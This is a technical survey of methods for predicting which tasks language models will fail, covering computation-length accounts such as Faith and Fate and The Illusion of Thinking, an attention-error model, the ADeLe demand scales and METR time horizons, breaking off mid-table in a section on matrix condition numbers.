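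Their cipher counts show how a proxy can mislead. A shift of 13 is by far the most common in C4, yet GPT-4 did better with shifts of 1 and 3. McCoy and colleagues suggest that GPT-4's training data contained a different mix of documents, since a shift of 13 appears mainly in online forums and the other two mainly in explanations of ciphers. This is plausible, but one could explain away almost any failed prediction in the same way. An evaluator can guard against that by choosing the proxy and recording the expected ranking before running the model. Reasoning models are harder to assess with this method because they are also trained by solving problems, and counts from web text do not show which problems their developers used.

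## The view that failures follow the length of the computation

On this view, a model fails when a task needs too many steps, even if each step is easy. Length here means the number of steps or symbols, not the time a person would need. It is easier to measure than a problem's familiarity because anyone can work it out without seeing the model's training data. For example, reversing a list of 200 numbers takes about twice as many steps as reversing a list of 100. Researchers largely agree that language models become less accurate as repetitive tasks get longer, but they disagree about whether the decline reflects a limit on reasoning or only a build-up of small errors.

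### The case for a limit on reasoning

In *Faith and Fate* (2023), Dziri, Lu and colleagues described each task as a *computation graph*, whose nodes are intermediate results and whose arrows run from each result to the ones that depend on it. For 7 × 49, the graph includes 7 × 9 = 63, the carried 6, 7 × 4 = 28 and the sum 34. They tested language models on multiplication, logic puzzles and a problem about choosing numbers from a list. Accuracy fell from nearly perfect to nearly zero as the problems grew. GPT-4 multiplied two three-digit numbers correctly only 59% of the time.

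Lack of training does not seem to explain these failures. Dziri and colleagues trained GPT-3 on about 1.8 million multiplication problems. It became almost perfect on problems of the sizes it had trained on but failed on larger ones. Training on the full written working gave the same pattern, and so did training far beyond the point where accuracy levelled off. The model also did better on problems whose partial calculations were common in its training data. Dziri and colleagues concluded that transformers match memorised pieces of a calculation instead of learning the method.

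They also argued mathematically that errors compound. Suppose each step has a chance ε of going wrong, and a wrong result has at most a chance d of becoming right again by luck. The probability sₙ of being right after n steps then satisfies

sₙ ≤ (1 − ε − d) · sₙ₋₁ + d.

If ε is 1% and d is 0.01%, accuracy is at most 37% after 100 steps and eventually falls to about 1%. Real models do not follow this scheme exactly. For products of four-digit and two-digit numbers, a size not included in training, 82.3% of the correct answers had at least one error in the working. Dziri and colleagues took this as a sign of memorisation.

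*The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2025) extended the argument to reasoning models, using four puzzles of adjustable size. In the Tower of Hanoi, the solver moves a stack of disks between three pegs, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution for n disks takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves. In Checkers Jumping, n red and n blue checkers swap sides along a row in (n + 1)² − 1 moves. In River Crossing, pairs of people cross in a small boat under rules about who may stay together, and in Blocks World, the solver restacks blocks. A simulator checked every move in 25 attempts per model at each size.

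Accuracy declined as the puzzles grew and then collapsed to nearly zero, starting at seven or eight disks in the Tower of Hanoi. The best evidence for a limit on reasoning is that accuracy in the Tower of Hanoi and Checkers Jumping collapsed at about the same size even when the models were given the algorithm and only had to follow it. Near that size, the models also wrote less reasoning, although they had plenty of their token allowance left.

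The same experiments show that length predicts failure poorly across different puzzles. Claude 3.7 Sonnet was nearly perfect on a Tower of Hanoi that takes 31 moves but failed a River Crossing puzzle that takes 11. Shojaee and colleagues suggest that River Crossing examples are scarce on the web, which would make the puzzle less familiar to the model. Length did not fully explain errors within one puzzle either. In Tower of Hanoi, Claude's first wrong move came before move 50 with 12 disks but after move 100 with 10 disks. If the chance of error per move were fixed, the first error would come at about the same point in both.

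### Replies to the puzzle experiments

The best-known reply is *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (Lawsen, 2025), written largely by the language model Claude Opus. According to The Decoder, Lawsen later called it a joke full of errors, but some of its objections are serious, and other researchers have tested them.

One objection is that the models ran out of room to answer. At about ten tokens per move, a limit of 64,000 tokens allows a complete solution for 12 disks but not for 13. Most models collapsed well before that. Lawsen argues that they chose to stop early, and quotes a model that cut its answer short "to avoid making this too long". Stopping early may explain some unfinished answers but cannot explain wrong moves. In their revised paper, Shojaee and colleagues report that with eight disks, which take 255 moves, the first wrong move came at around move 40. *Limits of Emergent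 Reasoning of Large Language Models in Agentic Frameworks* (2025) reports no truncated answers when models had 30,000 tokens for the same puzzle. In *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025), Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues asked Gemini 2.5 Pro for only a few moves at a time, and it still struggled from about eight disks.

The objection to River Crossing is stronger. The original experiments included puzzles with six or more pairs and a boat for three, which have no solution. Shojaee and colleagues have since dropped these puzzles and point out that most models already failed with three pairs. Dellibarda Varela and colleagues tested only solvable versions. Gemini reliably solved the puzzle for 100 pairs and a boat for four, but had the most trouble with four or five pairs and a boat for three. With the larger boat, one pair can stay aboard and ferry the others across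 one pair at a time. This takes 197 crossings for 100 pairs, far more than the small puzzles need, but each crossing is obvious.

Lawsen also asked several models to write a program that solves the puzzle for 15 disks, and reports very high accuracy from a small number of trials. The models evidently knew the method, even though they could not carry it out move by move. Shojaee and colleagues reply that a teacher who sets an integration problem wants to see the student's working, not a computer's output. This distinction hardly matters to a user with access to software, but it matters for predicting failure, because a model that runs a program will fail on different instances from one that writes out every move.

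### Carrying out a known plan

*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) separates planning from execution with a task that needs no plan. The model receives a dictionary that maps common words to numbers. On each turn it sees one word, looks up its number and adds it to a running total. Without written reasoning, Qwen3-32B was almost perfect on the first turn, but by turn 15 fewer than half of its runs were still free of errors.

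If every step succeeds independently with probability p, half of all runs complete ln(0.5)/ln(p) steps without an error. That is 69 steps when p is 99% and 693 when it is 99.9%. A small improvement per step can therefore make a model equally reliable on tasks ten times as long, and a sharp drop in accuracy at some length need not reflect a fundamental barrier.

However, Sinha and colleagues found that p did not stay constant. Accuracy per turn fell as runs went on, partly because the models were influenced by their own earlier mistakes. When the researchers planted wrong totals in the history, accuracy on later turns fell, even in very large models. Qwen3 models that reasoned before answering did not show this effect. Reasoning models could also handle much longer tasks in a single turn. At 80% accuracy, GPT-5 managed 2,176 additions, Claude 4 Sonnet 432 and Gemini 2.5 Pro 120. The length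 at which a model starts to fail therefore differs between models, so an evaluator has to measure it for each one.

### Small errors that build up to a threshold

*A Model of Errors in Transformers* (Raju and Netrapalli, 2026) gives a formula for how accuracy declines with length. It attributes the decline to small errors in *attention*, the mechanism that sets how much weight a transformer gives each token in its context. To add two long numbers, a model needs only two digits and a carry at each step. If it also gives a little weight to irrelevant digits, the resulting errors can accumulate over a long context, but they affect the output only when they are large enough to change the token the model writes.

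The formula is for tasks with one right answer, a small set of symbols and a repetitive method that uses only a few tokens at a time. It depends on four assumptions:

1. For a given prompt, the language model acts like a smaller transformer whose parameters differ slightly from those of one that does the task perfectly.
2. Before choosing a token, a transformer computes a vector, or list of numbers. The error is the difference between the model's vector and the perfect one. The model writes a wrong token exactly when the length of this error exceeds a threshold τ.
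3. The largest error during an answer has components in q independent directions. Across instances, each component follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance v.
4. The variance grows with the length c of the task as v = σ²c^(2α), where σ and α do not depend on c. If the errors from different tokens are unrelated, they partly cancel and α is 1/2. If they push in the same direction, α is 1.

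An answer is correct if the squares of the q components add up to less than τ². With r = qσ²/τ², the probability of this is

a = γ(q/2, q/(2rc^(2α))) / Γ(q/2),

where γ(x, y) is the integral of t^(x−1)e^(−t) from 0 to y, and Γ(x) is the same integral from 0 to infinity. Raju and Netrapalli call r a noise rate and interpret q as roughly the number of wrong tokens that compete with the right one. They acknowledge that the assumptions are simplifications. In particular, they chose the normal distribution for convenience, and a different one would change the formula.

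The account also fits a result that Shojaee and colleagues used against their critics. Language models usually pick tokens partly at random, so a long answer gives them many chances to pick a bad one. Shojaee and colleagues removed this randomness from DeepSeek-R1, and its accuracy still collapsed. In Raju and Netrapalli's model, the errors come from the calculation done before each token is chosen, so removing the randomness would not get rid of them.

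### A worked case

The formula becomes simple when q = 2 and α = 1:

a = 1 − exp(−1/(rc²)).

The error is like a dart thrown at a circular target of radius τ. The answer is right if the dart lands inside the circle, and the throws become more scattered as the task gets longer. The table compares this formula, at r = 0.0001, with the usual assumption that each step fails independently, which *When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?* (2026) still uses as an idealised case. The two columns match at a length of 100.

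| Length c | Accuracy with accumulated errors | Accuracy with independent errors |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 100.0% | 91.2% |
| 50 | 98.2% | 79.5% |
| 100 | 63.2% | 63.2% |
| 200 | 22.1% | 40.0% |
| 400 | 6.1% | 16.0% |
| 2,000 | 0.25% | 0.01% |

When errors accumulate, accuracy stays near 100% for short computations and then drops steeply as length increases, which could look like a sudden collapse of reasoning. A tester who tried only lengths up to 50 would find almost no errors and could easily overestimate the model's accuracy at 200.

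At very long lengths, accuracy declines more gently than it would under independent errors. When y is small, γ(q/2, y) is approximately y^(q/2) divided by q/2. Since y is proportional to c^(−2α), accuracy falls as c^(−αq). In the worked case, doubling the length of a long task cuts accuracy to about a quarter. The paper's main text gives the exponent as −2αq, which would cut accuracy to a sixteenth, but the derivation in its appendix agrees with −αq.

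### How well the formula fits

Raju and Netrapalli tested Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek R1 with about 200,000 prompts, usually 200 for each length. The eight tasks were reversing lists, repeatedly multiplying and adding numbers, choosing non-adjacent numbers with the largest sum, the Tower of Hanoi, multiplication, binary addition, and decimal addition with and without a prescribed algorithm. They fitted r and q separately for each model and task. The formula matched the results well in nearly every case, but it had some systematic errors, such as overestimating Flash's accuracy on short lists.

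In the Tower of Hanoi test, the prompt included a rule for every move, and the disks' labels were shuffled so that a memorised solution would not work. The fitted values imply that accuracy falls to 50% at about 37 moves for DeepSeek R1, 69 for Flash and 130 for Pro. Raju and Netrapalli see the good fit as evidence of accumulated errors rather than a failure of reasoning. Shojaee and colleagues also supplied an algorithm and saw the same decline, but they concluded that reasoning had failed. The dispute is therefore partly about whether carrying out a known method counts as reasoning.

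The formula failed completely for Pro on ordinary decimal addition, where accuracy varied erratically with length. Raju and Netrapalli suspected that Pro was using different methods for numbers of different lengths, which would violate the assumption of a single transformer. When they wrote a new prompt that broke addition into seven steps and avoided the word "addition", Pro's accuracy followed the formula. This supports their explanation, but an evaluator still can't assume the formula will hold, even for a task as simple as addition.

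The fits are better evidence for the shape of the curve than for the mechanism. Setting α to 1/2 fits the data as well on average as setting it to 1, so the tests do not show whether the errors push in the same direction. Raju and Netrapalli prefer 1 because it gives values of q that are easier to interpret. Even so, q for the multiply-and-add task is 13.9 for Flash, 2.8 for DeepSeek and 1.0 for Pro, and the theory does not explain why the three models differ so much. For Pro's addition with the prescribed algorithm, q is 0.56, which is hard to interpret as a number of directions.

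Other mechanisms can produce a plateau followed by a steep drop. If the chance of an error at each step grew in proportion to the number of steps already taken, accuracy at length c would be exp(−kc²) for some constant k. With k set to give 63.2% at a length of 100, accuracy would be 89% at 50 and 16% at 200. *Targeted Retrieval, Compact Representations* (2026), which fits similar curves to models counting items in long texts, warns that a good fit does not establish that steps fail independently. The same caution applies here, because Raju and Netrapalli inferred the attention errors from the models' answers rather than measuring them.

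Changing the prompt is a more practical test. If models confuse similar digits, labelling each digit with its position should help. Raju and Netrapalli told Flash to turn the numbers into polynomials before multiplying them, so that 34 becomes 3x + 4 and each digit is labelled by its power of x. Flash then did better than Pro did with the ordinary prompt. When one factor is 7869, the fitted values put Flash's accuracy at 50% when the other factor has about 17 digits, compared with 8 for Flash and 12 for Pro with the ordinary prompt. The new prompt also prescribed a different method and told the model to check its conversions carefully, so the labels may not account for all of the improvement.

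### From error rates to single instances

The formula predicts the error rate at a given length, but not which tasks of that length will fail. In the worked case, every task of length 100 has a 36.8% chance of failure, so on those tasks alone the formula predicts failures no better than chance (an AUROC of 0.5). On an equal mix of tasks of length 50, 100 and 200, its AUROC is about 0.86 because it ranks longer tasks as riskier. In the Collatz task, by contrast, loop length distinguishes the inputs that fail from others of the same size.

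Newer models have replaced all three that Raju and Netrapalli tested. In *LEAD*, Pushkin and Abbé (2026) examined where errors occur in later models, including GPT-5.2 and o4-mini, though they did not test the formula. They gave the model the solution strategy and one position at a time, and asked only for the next move and the resulting position, so there was no long history in which errors could accumulate.

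In the Tower of Hanoi with up to 12 disks, o4-mini's error rate was at most 8% on every step. When errors are this rare and scattered, asking the model each question several times and taking the most common answer removes nearly all of them. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) used one-step questions, voting and a filter for suspicious responses to complete more than a million moves without a mistake. A long computation can therefore succeed if someone divides it into steps that the model usually gets right.

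Checkers Jumping was harder than the Tower of Hanoi, even though its solutions are much shorter. With 13 checkers of each colour it takes 195 moves, compared with 4,095 for a tower of 12 disks. Most steps had error rates near zero, but on a few, o4-mini was wrong more than half the time. Voting does not help there, because most of the votes are wrong. These errors usually occurred when the model had to copy a long row of identical checkers. On its hardest steps, o4-mini tended to leave out a red checker, while GPT-5.2 tended to add a blue one.

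These mistakes are consistent with attention confusing similar tokens, but they depend more on the arrangement of the board than on the number of moves. Hanoi disks have different numbers, which may be why models copy them more reliably. Pushkin and Abbé suggest numbering the checkers too, but have not tested this. They found that asking for eight moves at a time and combining overlapping predictions raised o4-mini's success rate with 13 checkers of each colour to 76%, while the one-move method failed. The hard steps also differed between models, so an evaluator would have to find them separately for each model.

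## The view that failures follow graded demands shared by many tasks

An evaluator can grade every question on the same scales, such as how much logical reasoning or scientific knowledge it requires. If a few scales capture most of what makes questions hard, a model should fail wherever a question demands more of some ability than the model has. The alternative is to rely on features of one kind of problem, such as the condition number of a matrix or the minimum number of moves in a Tower of Hanoi puzzle. Those features don't apply to a question about contract law, and because people ask language models about thousands of subjects, an evaluator using them would need a new theory for each subject.

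The most developed form of this idea is ADeLe, short for "annotated demand levels". Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025) introduced it in *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, and *Nature* published a revised version in 2026. A *demand level* is a graded score for how much of one ability a question requires.

### Difficulty inferred from test results

Designers of human exams met the same problem long ago. *Item response theory* starts from a table of which test-takers answered which questions correctly. From this it estimates an ability for each person and a difficulty for each question, on a common scale. In the simplest version, the Rasch model, a test-taker of ability θ answers a question of difficulty b correctly with probability

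p = 1/(1 + e^−(θ − b)).

The chance of success is 50% when ability equals difficulty, 73% when ability is one unit higher and 27% when it is one unit lower. Other versions add a slope for each question, which measures how sharply the question separates strong from weak test-takers, and a minimum success rate for questions that people can guess.

Researchers have applied the theory to language models, for example to estimate a model's benchmark score from a small subset of the questions. It is less useful for predicting failures, because a new question has no estimated difficulty until a range of models has answered it. The estimates also depend on which models took the test. Zhou and colleagues give an example from factor analysis, a related method. One research group used it to find three underlying abilities in language models, and a few months later another group found only one, most likely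 because it used a different sample of models.

The linear logistic test model, an extension from 1973, calculates a question's difficulty from a list of the things the question requires, so an evaluator can apply it to new questions. However, it gives each test-taker only one ability. ADeLe grades each requirement and estimates a separate ability for each. It also fits each language model separately, so adding a new model never changes the results for the old ones.

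### Scoring questions with rubrics

ADeLe has 18 scales, each with a written rubric. Eleven cover abilities such as logical reasoning, verbal comprehension and modelling other people's minds, and five cover fields of knowledge. The other two cover unfamiliarity and length, which make a question harder without calling for more ability. *Atypicality* is how unlikely the question is to have appeared on the internet, in textbooks or in tests, and *volume* grows with the logarithm of the time a competent person would need.

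Scores run from 0 to 5+, and the rubrics give three example questions for each level. According to *Tracking AI progress across 18 cognitive dimensions*, a post from the General-Purpose AI Policy Lab, level 1 on most of the knowledge scales is what people learn in elementary school, level 3 is high school and level 5 is graduate study. In an example from Zhou and colleagues, a well-known psychology test might score 4 for modelling minds and 0 for quantitative reasoning. In the test, Anne moves Sally's marble while Sally is away, and the test-taker has to say where Sally will look for it.

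A nineteenth score, *unguessability*, is the percentage chance that a guess will be wrong. A multiple-choice question with four options scores 75.

Zhou and colleagues had OpenAI's language model GPT-4o apply the rubrics to 16,108 questions from 63 tasks in 20 benchmarks. Five people also scored a sample of the questions and reached a consensus. GPT-4o's agreement with this consensus averaged 0.86 on an index where 0.7 usually counts as good agreement. Individual scores could still differ widely. For a multiple-choice question about the results of fertilization, the people gave a 0 for knowledge of applied sciences and GPT-4o gave a 4.

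The scores show that a benchmark's name is a poor guide to what its questions require. A set of civil service exam questions meant to test logical reasoning also makes considerable demands on nearly every other scale. Three benchmarks for reasoning about time cover such a narrow range of levels that they can hardly distinguish a good model from a better one. A model's average on a "reasoning" benchmark may therefore be of little use for predicting how it will do on other reasoning questions.

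### From success curves to abilities

Zhou and colleagues then run a language model on the questions and plot its success rate against each demand. A plot of all the questions would mislead because questions that need advanced chemistry often need advanced reasoning too, so at each level of a demand they keep only the questions on which no other demand is higher. They fit a logistic curve to the success rates and define the model's *ability* as the level at which it has a 50% chance of success. In practice they calculate the area under the curve, which is almost the same number when the curve starts near 100%.

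For Llama-3.1-405B, a large model from Meta, 3,785 questions passed this filter for knowledge of the natural sciences. The model got 62% of them right, and its ability was 4.3. Unlike accuracy, ability does not depend on the mix of questions if the curve fits. Zhou and colleagues point out that repeating the 699 level-5 questions 500 times would lower the model's accuracy to below 40% but leave its ability at 4.3.

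Across the 15 language models in the study, a model's knowledge depended mostly on its size. Models that reason before answering were clearly better at logic, mathematics and modelling minds, although only about 300 questions tested the last of these. A small reasoning model should therefore fail more often on questions that need obscure facts than on questions that need many deductions.

The filter can attribute a failure to the wrong ability. *Tracking AI progress across 18 cognitive dimensions* gives the example of a question that needs level 4 in the formal sciences and level 3 in the natural sciences, and a model whose ability is 6 in the formal sciences and 1 in the natural sciences. The model will probably fail because it doesn't know enough natural science, but the failure counts against its formal-science ability, and the filter removes the question from the natural-science curve.

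### One question, worked through

Suppose a four-option multiple-choice question asks for the right dose of an unusual drug for a patient with kidney disease. The demand levels and abilities in this table are invented, and the last column applies the Rasch formula to each demand separately.

| Demand | Level required | Model's ability | Difference | Chance of meeting the demand |
|---|---|---|---|---|
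| Knowledge of applied sciences | 5 | 3 | −2 | 12% |
| Quantitative reasoning | 3 | 4 | +1 | 73% |
| Each of the other 16 | 1 | 5 | +4 | 98% |

An evaluator would predict that the model will fail and could also explain why. The model lacks the medical knowledge, so easier arithmetic would not help much.

It is harder to turn the 18 chances into one forecast. Zhou and colleagues tried a formula that averages them together with the chance of a lucky guess, which is 25% here. The version that ranked questions best was

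S = [(p₁^¼ + p₂^¼ + … + p₁₉^¼)/19]⁴,

where the p's are the 19 chances. For the dosing question it gives 83%, because the 16 easy demands outweigh the one that the model can't meet. Raising the model's medical knowledge from 3 to 5 would lift the forecast only to 88%. An average treats abilities as if they could stand in for one another, and usually they can't. In tests on the 15 models, the formula's AUROC averaged 0.76, but its expected calibration error was 0.11, so it was better at ranking questions than at giving probabilities.

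One ability can sometimes replace another. *Tracking AI progress across 18 cognitive dimensions* describes a question about the distance between two villages, with documents for calculating it. A model that has memorised the distance can answer without the careful reading and geometry that the question seems to require.

Results from a 14-billion-parameter DeepSeek reasoning model suggest that small increases in several demands can add up. The model scored 61.8% on the easy half of OlymMATH, a set of olympiad problems, and 13.3% on the hard half. Zhou and colleagues attribute the drop to more of the hard problems requiring level 4 reasoning, which is close to the model's ability. Under the Rasch formula, however, a drop this large would require an increase of about 2.4 levels, and the average reasoning level seems to have risen by less than one. Either this model's success rate falls much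 faster with rising demands than the formula predicts, or increases in other demands, such as metacognition and volume, contributed substantially to the drop.

### Training an assessor on the scores

An assessor is a second model trained to predict the first one's success. It learns from past results how much each shortfall matters, so no formula is needed. Zhou and colleagues trained a separate assessor for each language model, using only that model's results. Each assessor is a random forest, which averages the predictions of many decision trees, and takes the 19 scores as input.

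Zhou and colleagues compared it with two assessors that work from the text of the question. One uses word embeddings, which represent each word as a list of numbers, and the other is a small Llama model fine-tuned for this purpose. In the easiest test, the assessors were trained on other questions from the same tasks. In the harder tests, whole tasks or whole benchmarks were held back from training. The table gives averages over the 15 language models, weighted toward the more accurate ones.

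| Assessor's input | AUROC, familiar tasks | AUROC, new tasks | AUROC, new benchmarks | Calibration error, new benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 19 scores | 0.84 | 0.81 | 0.75 | 0.04 |
| Text, read by the trained Llama model | 0.84 | 0.79 | 0.69 | 0.12 |
| Text, as word embeddings | 0.81 | 0.74 | 0.48 | 0.11 |

The supplement to the *Nature* version gives nearly identical averages for the 19 scores. On familiar tasks, an assessor fitted to these scores is no better than the trained Llama model at ranking questions. Once the questions have scores, fitting the assessor takes four seconds on a laptop chip, compared with 300 hours on a graphics processor for the Llama model. The assessor also has a lower calibration error, 0.01 compared with 0.04.

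On new benchmarks, the 19 scores have a clear advantage in ranking over the trained Llama model for ordinary language models, but very little for some reasoning models. For GPT-4o, the scores had an AUROC of 0.83, compared with 0.74 for the Llama model. For o1, OpenAI's reasoning model and the most accurate of the 15, the AUROCs were 0.71 and 0.70. The o1 assessor's AUROC was 0.85 on familiar tasks and 0.81 on new ones, so most of the decline came with new benchmarks. Leading models now usually reason before they answer, so the o1 results are a better guide than the averages.

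Zhou and colleagues attribute the decline mainly to gaps in the data. The 20 benchmarks cover only some combinations of demands, so a new benchmark may require a combination that was absent from the assessor's training data. They expect that a wider range of questions would raise accuracy on new benchmarks to the level for familiar tasks, but they have not tested this.

### How much the 19 scores add

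On new benchmarks, a single difficulty rating does nearly as well as all 19 scores. Zhou and colleagues had GPT-4o rate each question's difficulty from 1 to 5, without a rubric. An assessor that used only this rating had an average AUROC of 0.73 on familiar tasks and about 0.70 on both new tasks and new benchmarks. Using all 19 scores raised the average by about 0.11 on familiar and new tasks, but by only about 0.05 on new benchmarks. On those benchmarks, the single rating was slightly better for the two largest of the four DeepSeek reasoning models. A single rating can't show which ability a model lacks, so an evaluator who wants to know why a model fails would still need the separate scales.

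Some of the predictive power comes from scores that do not measure ability. An assessor that used only atypicality, volume and unguessability reached 0.74 on familiar tasks but only 0.64 on new benchmarks. Removing these three scores and keeping the 16 ability scores reduced accuracy only slightly, to 0.83 on familiar tasks and 0.73 on new benchmarks. The ability scores evidently overlap with the other three and transfer better to new benchmarks. The most informative single score measured whether a question requires the model to recognise the limits of its own knowledge.

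Even an AUROC of 0.84 means the assessor rates a random failure as more likely to succeed than a random success about one time in six. Zhou and colleagues attribute some of these errors to missing features, such as finer distinctions among the hardest questions. They regard other causes as irreducible, including lucky guesses, memorised questions, and randomness in the models' answers. Two wordings of the same question can also have the same demand levels but get different answers. Mistakes in grading and in demand scores add noise, so even a perfect assessor would look imperfect on these data. Memorisation seems reducible, though, because a developer with access to the training data could search it for the question.

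### Differences between benchmarks

An AUROC that pools questions from many benchmarks can be high even if the assessor can't predict which questions within a benchmark the model will get wrong. Suppose a model gets 90% of the questions right on one benchmark and 30% on another of the same size. An assessor that gives every question its benchmark's average has an AUROC of 0.81 on the combined set, although it is no better than chance within either benchmark. This assessor would help someone decide which kind of work to give the model, but not which answers to check in a set of similar questions.

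The results for word embeddings on new benchmarks look like an effect of pooling. Their AUROC was 0.40 for GPT-4o and 0.39 for Llama-3.1-405B, well below the 0.5 expected from an assessor with no predictive information. Holding back benchmarks can cause this. Without an easy benchmark, the remaining questions are harder on average, so an assessor fitted to them will underestimate success on the easy one. Similarly, it will overestimate success on a hard benchmark that was held back. In the example with two benchmarks, an assessor that forecast each benchmark from the other's average would have an AUROC of only 0.19. The effect is much weaker with 20 benchmarks, but in the same direction.

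The gap between 0.75 for the 19 scores and 0.48 for word embeddings therefore probably overstates how much more informative the scores are about individual questions. An evaluator could check this by calculating the AUROC within each benchmark and averaging the results.

### Changing the model that scores the questions

A language model assigns the demand levels, so a different model might assign different levels and change the predictions. Zhou and colleagues repeated the scoring with two other models.

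| Model that scored the questions | Agreement with people | AUROC, familiar tasks | AUROC, new tasks | AUROC, new benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.86 | 0.84 | 0.81 | 0.75 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.83 | 0.84 | 0.81 | 0.74 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.74 | 0.80 | 0.76 | 0.71 |

The average results barely depend on whether GPT-4o or DeepSeek-V3 does the scoring. The choice matters more for o1, whose AUROC on new benchmarks was 0.71 with GPT-4o's scores and 0.67 with DeepSeek-V3's. The 0.67 is no better than the AUROC obtained with a single difficulty rating.

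GPT-4o, which scored the questions, was also the most predictable of the 15 models that answered them. It was still the most predictable when DeepSeek-V3 or the small Llama model did the scoring, so the main explanation can't be that GPT-4o rated as hard whatever it found hard itself. Anyone who replaces GPT-4o with a newer scorer will need to rescore the old questions unless the two scorers agree closely, because a level 4 from one may not mean the same as a level 4 from the other.

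### Models beyond the top of the scale

ADeLe has few questions hard enough to challenge strong models, and no level above 5. The best of the 15 models still answered many level-5 questions correctly, so the level at which they would succeed half the time lies beyond the data. To complete the curve, Zhou and colleagues add an artificial point at level 20, where they assume every model fails, and give it half of the total weight. An ability score of 7 therefore depends partly on that assumption. Zhou and colleagues propose a second set of rubrics, from 5 to 10+, for the questions now at the top level.

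The difficulty has grown as models have improved. *Tracking AI progress across 18 cognitive dimensions* collects ability profiles for 21 language models and plots them by release date. On every group of scales, at least one model has passed level 5, and progress looks close to linear. The post warns that the strongest models' scores now mainly reflect how reliably they answer questions well within their reach. The set includes no Claude models, and the tests used only text, without tools. Such profiles can describe past progress, but they are a weak basis for predicting where a leading model of late 2026 will fail.

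### Difficulty for people

Difficulty can also be measured by how hard people find a question, instead of by a rubric. In a separate 2024 *Nature* paper, Zhou and other colleagues compared language models' errors with this measure. The models made errors in every range of difficulty, so a user can't assume that an answer is right because the question is easy.

People's direct forecasts are not much better. Zhou and colleagues cite a study by Nicholas Carlini in which people predicted GPT-4's performance only slightly better than chance. They also cite work by Vafa and colleagues, who found that people who have seen some of a model's earlier answers overestimate how well it will do, especially when the model is larger.

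Exam results give a firmer measure of human difficulty. *Tracking AI progress across 18 cognitive dimensions* used international success rates on 183 questions from TIMSS, a mathematics and science test, to place 13- and 14-year-olds on seven of ADeLe's groups of scales. Between mid-2023 and mid-2024, language models overtook a student at roughly the top 20% mark on all seven. This comparison helps readers interpret ADeLe's levels, but it does not show which questions a model will get wrong.

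### Time for people

Human completion time is easier to measure than difficulty and has no upper limit. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, pays skilled professionals to complete software tasks and averages the times of those who succeed. It then fits a logistic curve to a model's success rate against the logarithm of that time. A model's 50% *time horizon* is the task length at which the curve predicts a 50% success rate. Task length here is the time a person takes, not the time the model spends. The horizon is similar to an ADeLe ability, but uses one scale instead of 18.

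Tasks of similar length can have very different outcomes. GPT-5's 50% time horizon was about 2 hours and 17 minutes, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, it succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third and had mixed results on the rest. A forecast based on time alone would give all these tasks around a 50% chance of success.

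The time a task takes humans may hardly predict AI failure on short tasks. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed METR's results for 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. Difficulty for AI was nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes. Raising a model's horizon from 3 to 30 minutes is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Time also added little in ADeLe, whose volume scale ranked eighth out of 19 in importance, but most ADeLe questions are much shorter than METR's longest tasks.

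The human times are uncertain too, especially for long tasks. In METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more had measured times, and the rest had estimates. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) calculated that a systematic error as large as the usual difference between people would move every horizon up or down by a factor of 2.3. Counting people's failed attempts raised the horizons by 28 to 47%. The doubling time, which measures the rate of improvement, changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. Errors in the human times therefore matter more for predicting whether a model can do a particular ten-hour task than for tracking progress.

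Like ADeLe, METR ran short of hard tasks. The newsletter Understanding AI noted that the confidence interval for Claude Opus 4.6 was 5 to 66 hours because the model could solve some of the hardest tasks. By May 2026, METR was warning that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

METR added longer and more open-ended tasks in a November 2026 update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that models such as GPT-6 Astra can now complete tasks that take a person about a working week. The horizon is doubling about every 3.6 months.

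The same models did much worse on tasks that call for judgment. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes one task in which models had to design new evaluations of AI, and METR's staff considered none of the designs useful. In another, the models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. The time people need for a task would not identify tasks like these, since a short task can need as much judgment as a long one. ADeLe's scale for critical thinking might identify them, but its questions come from benchmarks with answers that a grader can check. To test the scale on judgment, an evaluator would need tasks like METR's and people to grade them.

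## Whether a predictive feature is a cause and carries over to new problems

A feature can separate a model's failures from its successes on one test set without being the reason the model fails. Suppose the long questions in a test all happen to be about tax law, and the model gets only these wrong because it was not trained on tax law. Length predicts the failures perfectly on that test. On new questions, a forecast based on length will wrongly predict failure on long questions about football and miss failures on short ones about tax law. The features behind all five views predicted failure in the data where researchers found them, so each may also predict failure there without causing it.

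A feature that causes failures can also stop predicting them. If it makes problems harder only under one training method, forecasts based on it will no longer hold once a developer switches methods.

### Equal condition numbers, unequal accuracy

An experiment in an appendix to Charton's 2022 paper is a hard test of the condition number, although Charton ran it for another purpose. The task is again matrix inversion, but the matrices are symmetric and five-by-five, and their eigenvalues follow the same seven distributions as in the eigenvalue experiments. The singular values of a symmetric matrix are the absolute values of its eigenvalues, so making every eigenvalue positive, as Charton did to produce the positive semicircle matrices, does not change the condition number. In the earlier two-by-two example, the condition number is 3 whether the eigenvalues are 3 and −1 or 3 and 1.

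The table gives the condition numbers of the seven test sets and the percentage of matrices that three of the models inverted correctly.

| Tested on | Median condition number | 90th percentile | Trained on semicircle | Trained on uniform | Trained on Laplace |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 6.3 | 38.9 | 18 | 76 | 75 |
| Positive semicircle | 9.5 | 51.7 | 1 | 76 | 76 |
| Semicircle | 9.4 | 52.0 | 81 | 67 | 65 |
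| Gaussian | 9.0 | 57.4 | 25 | 63 | 65 |
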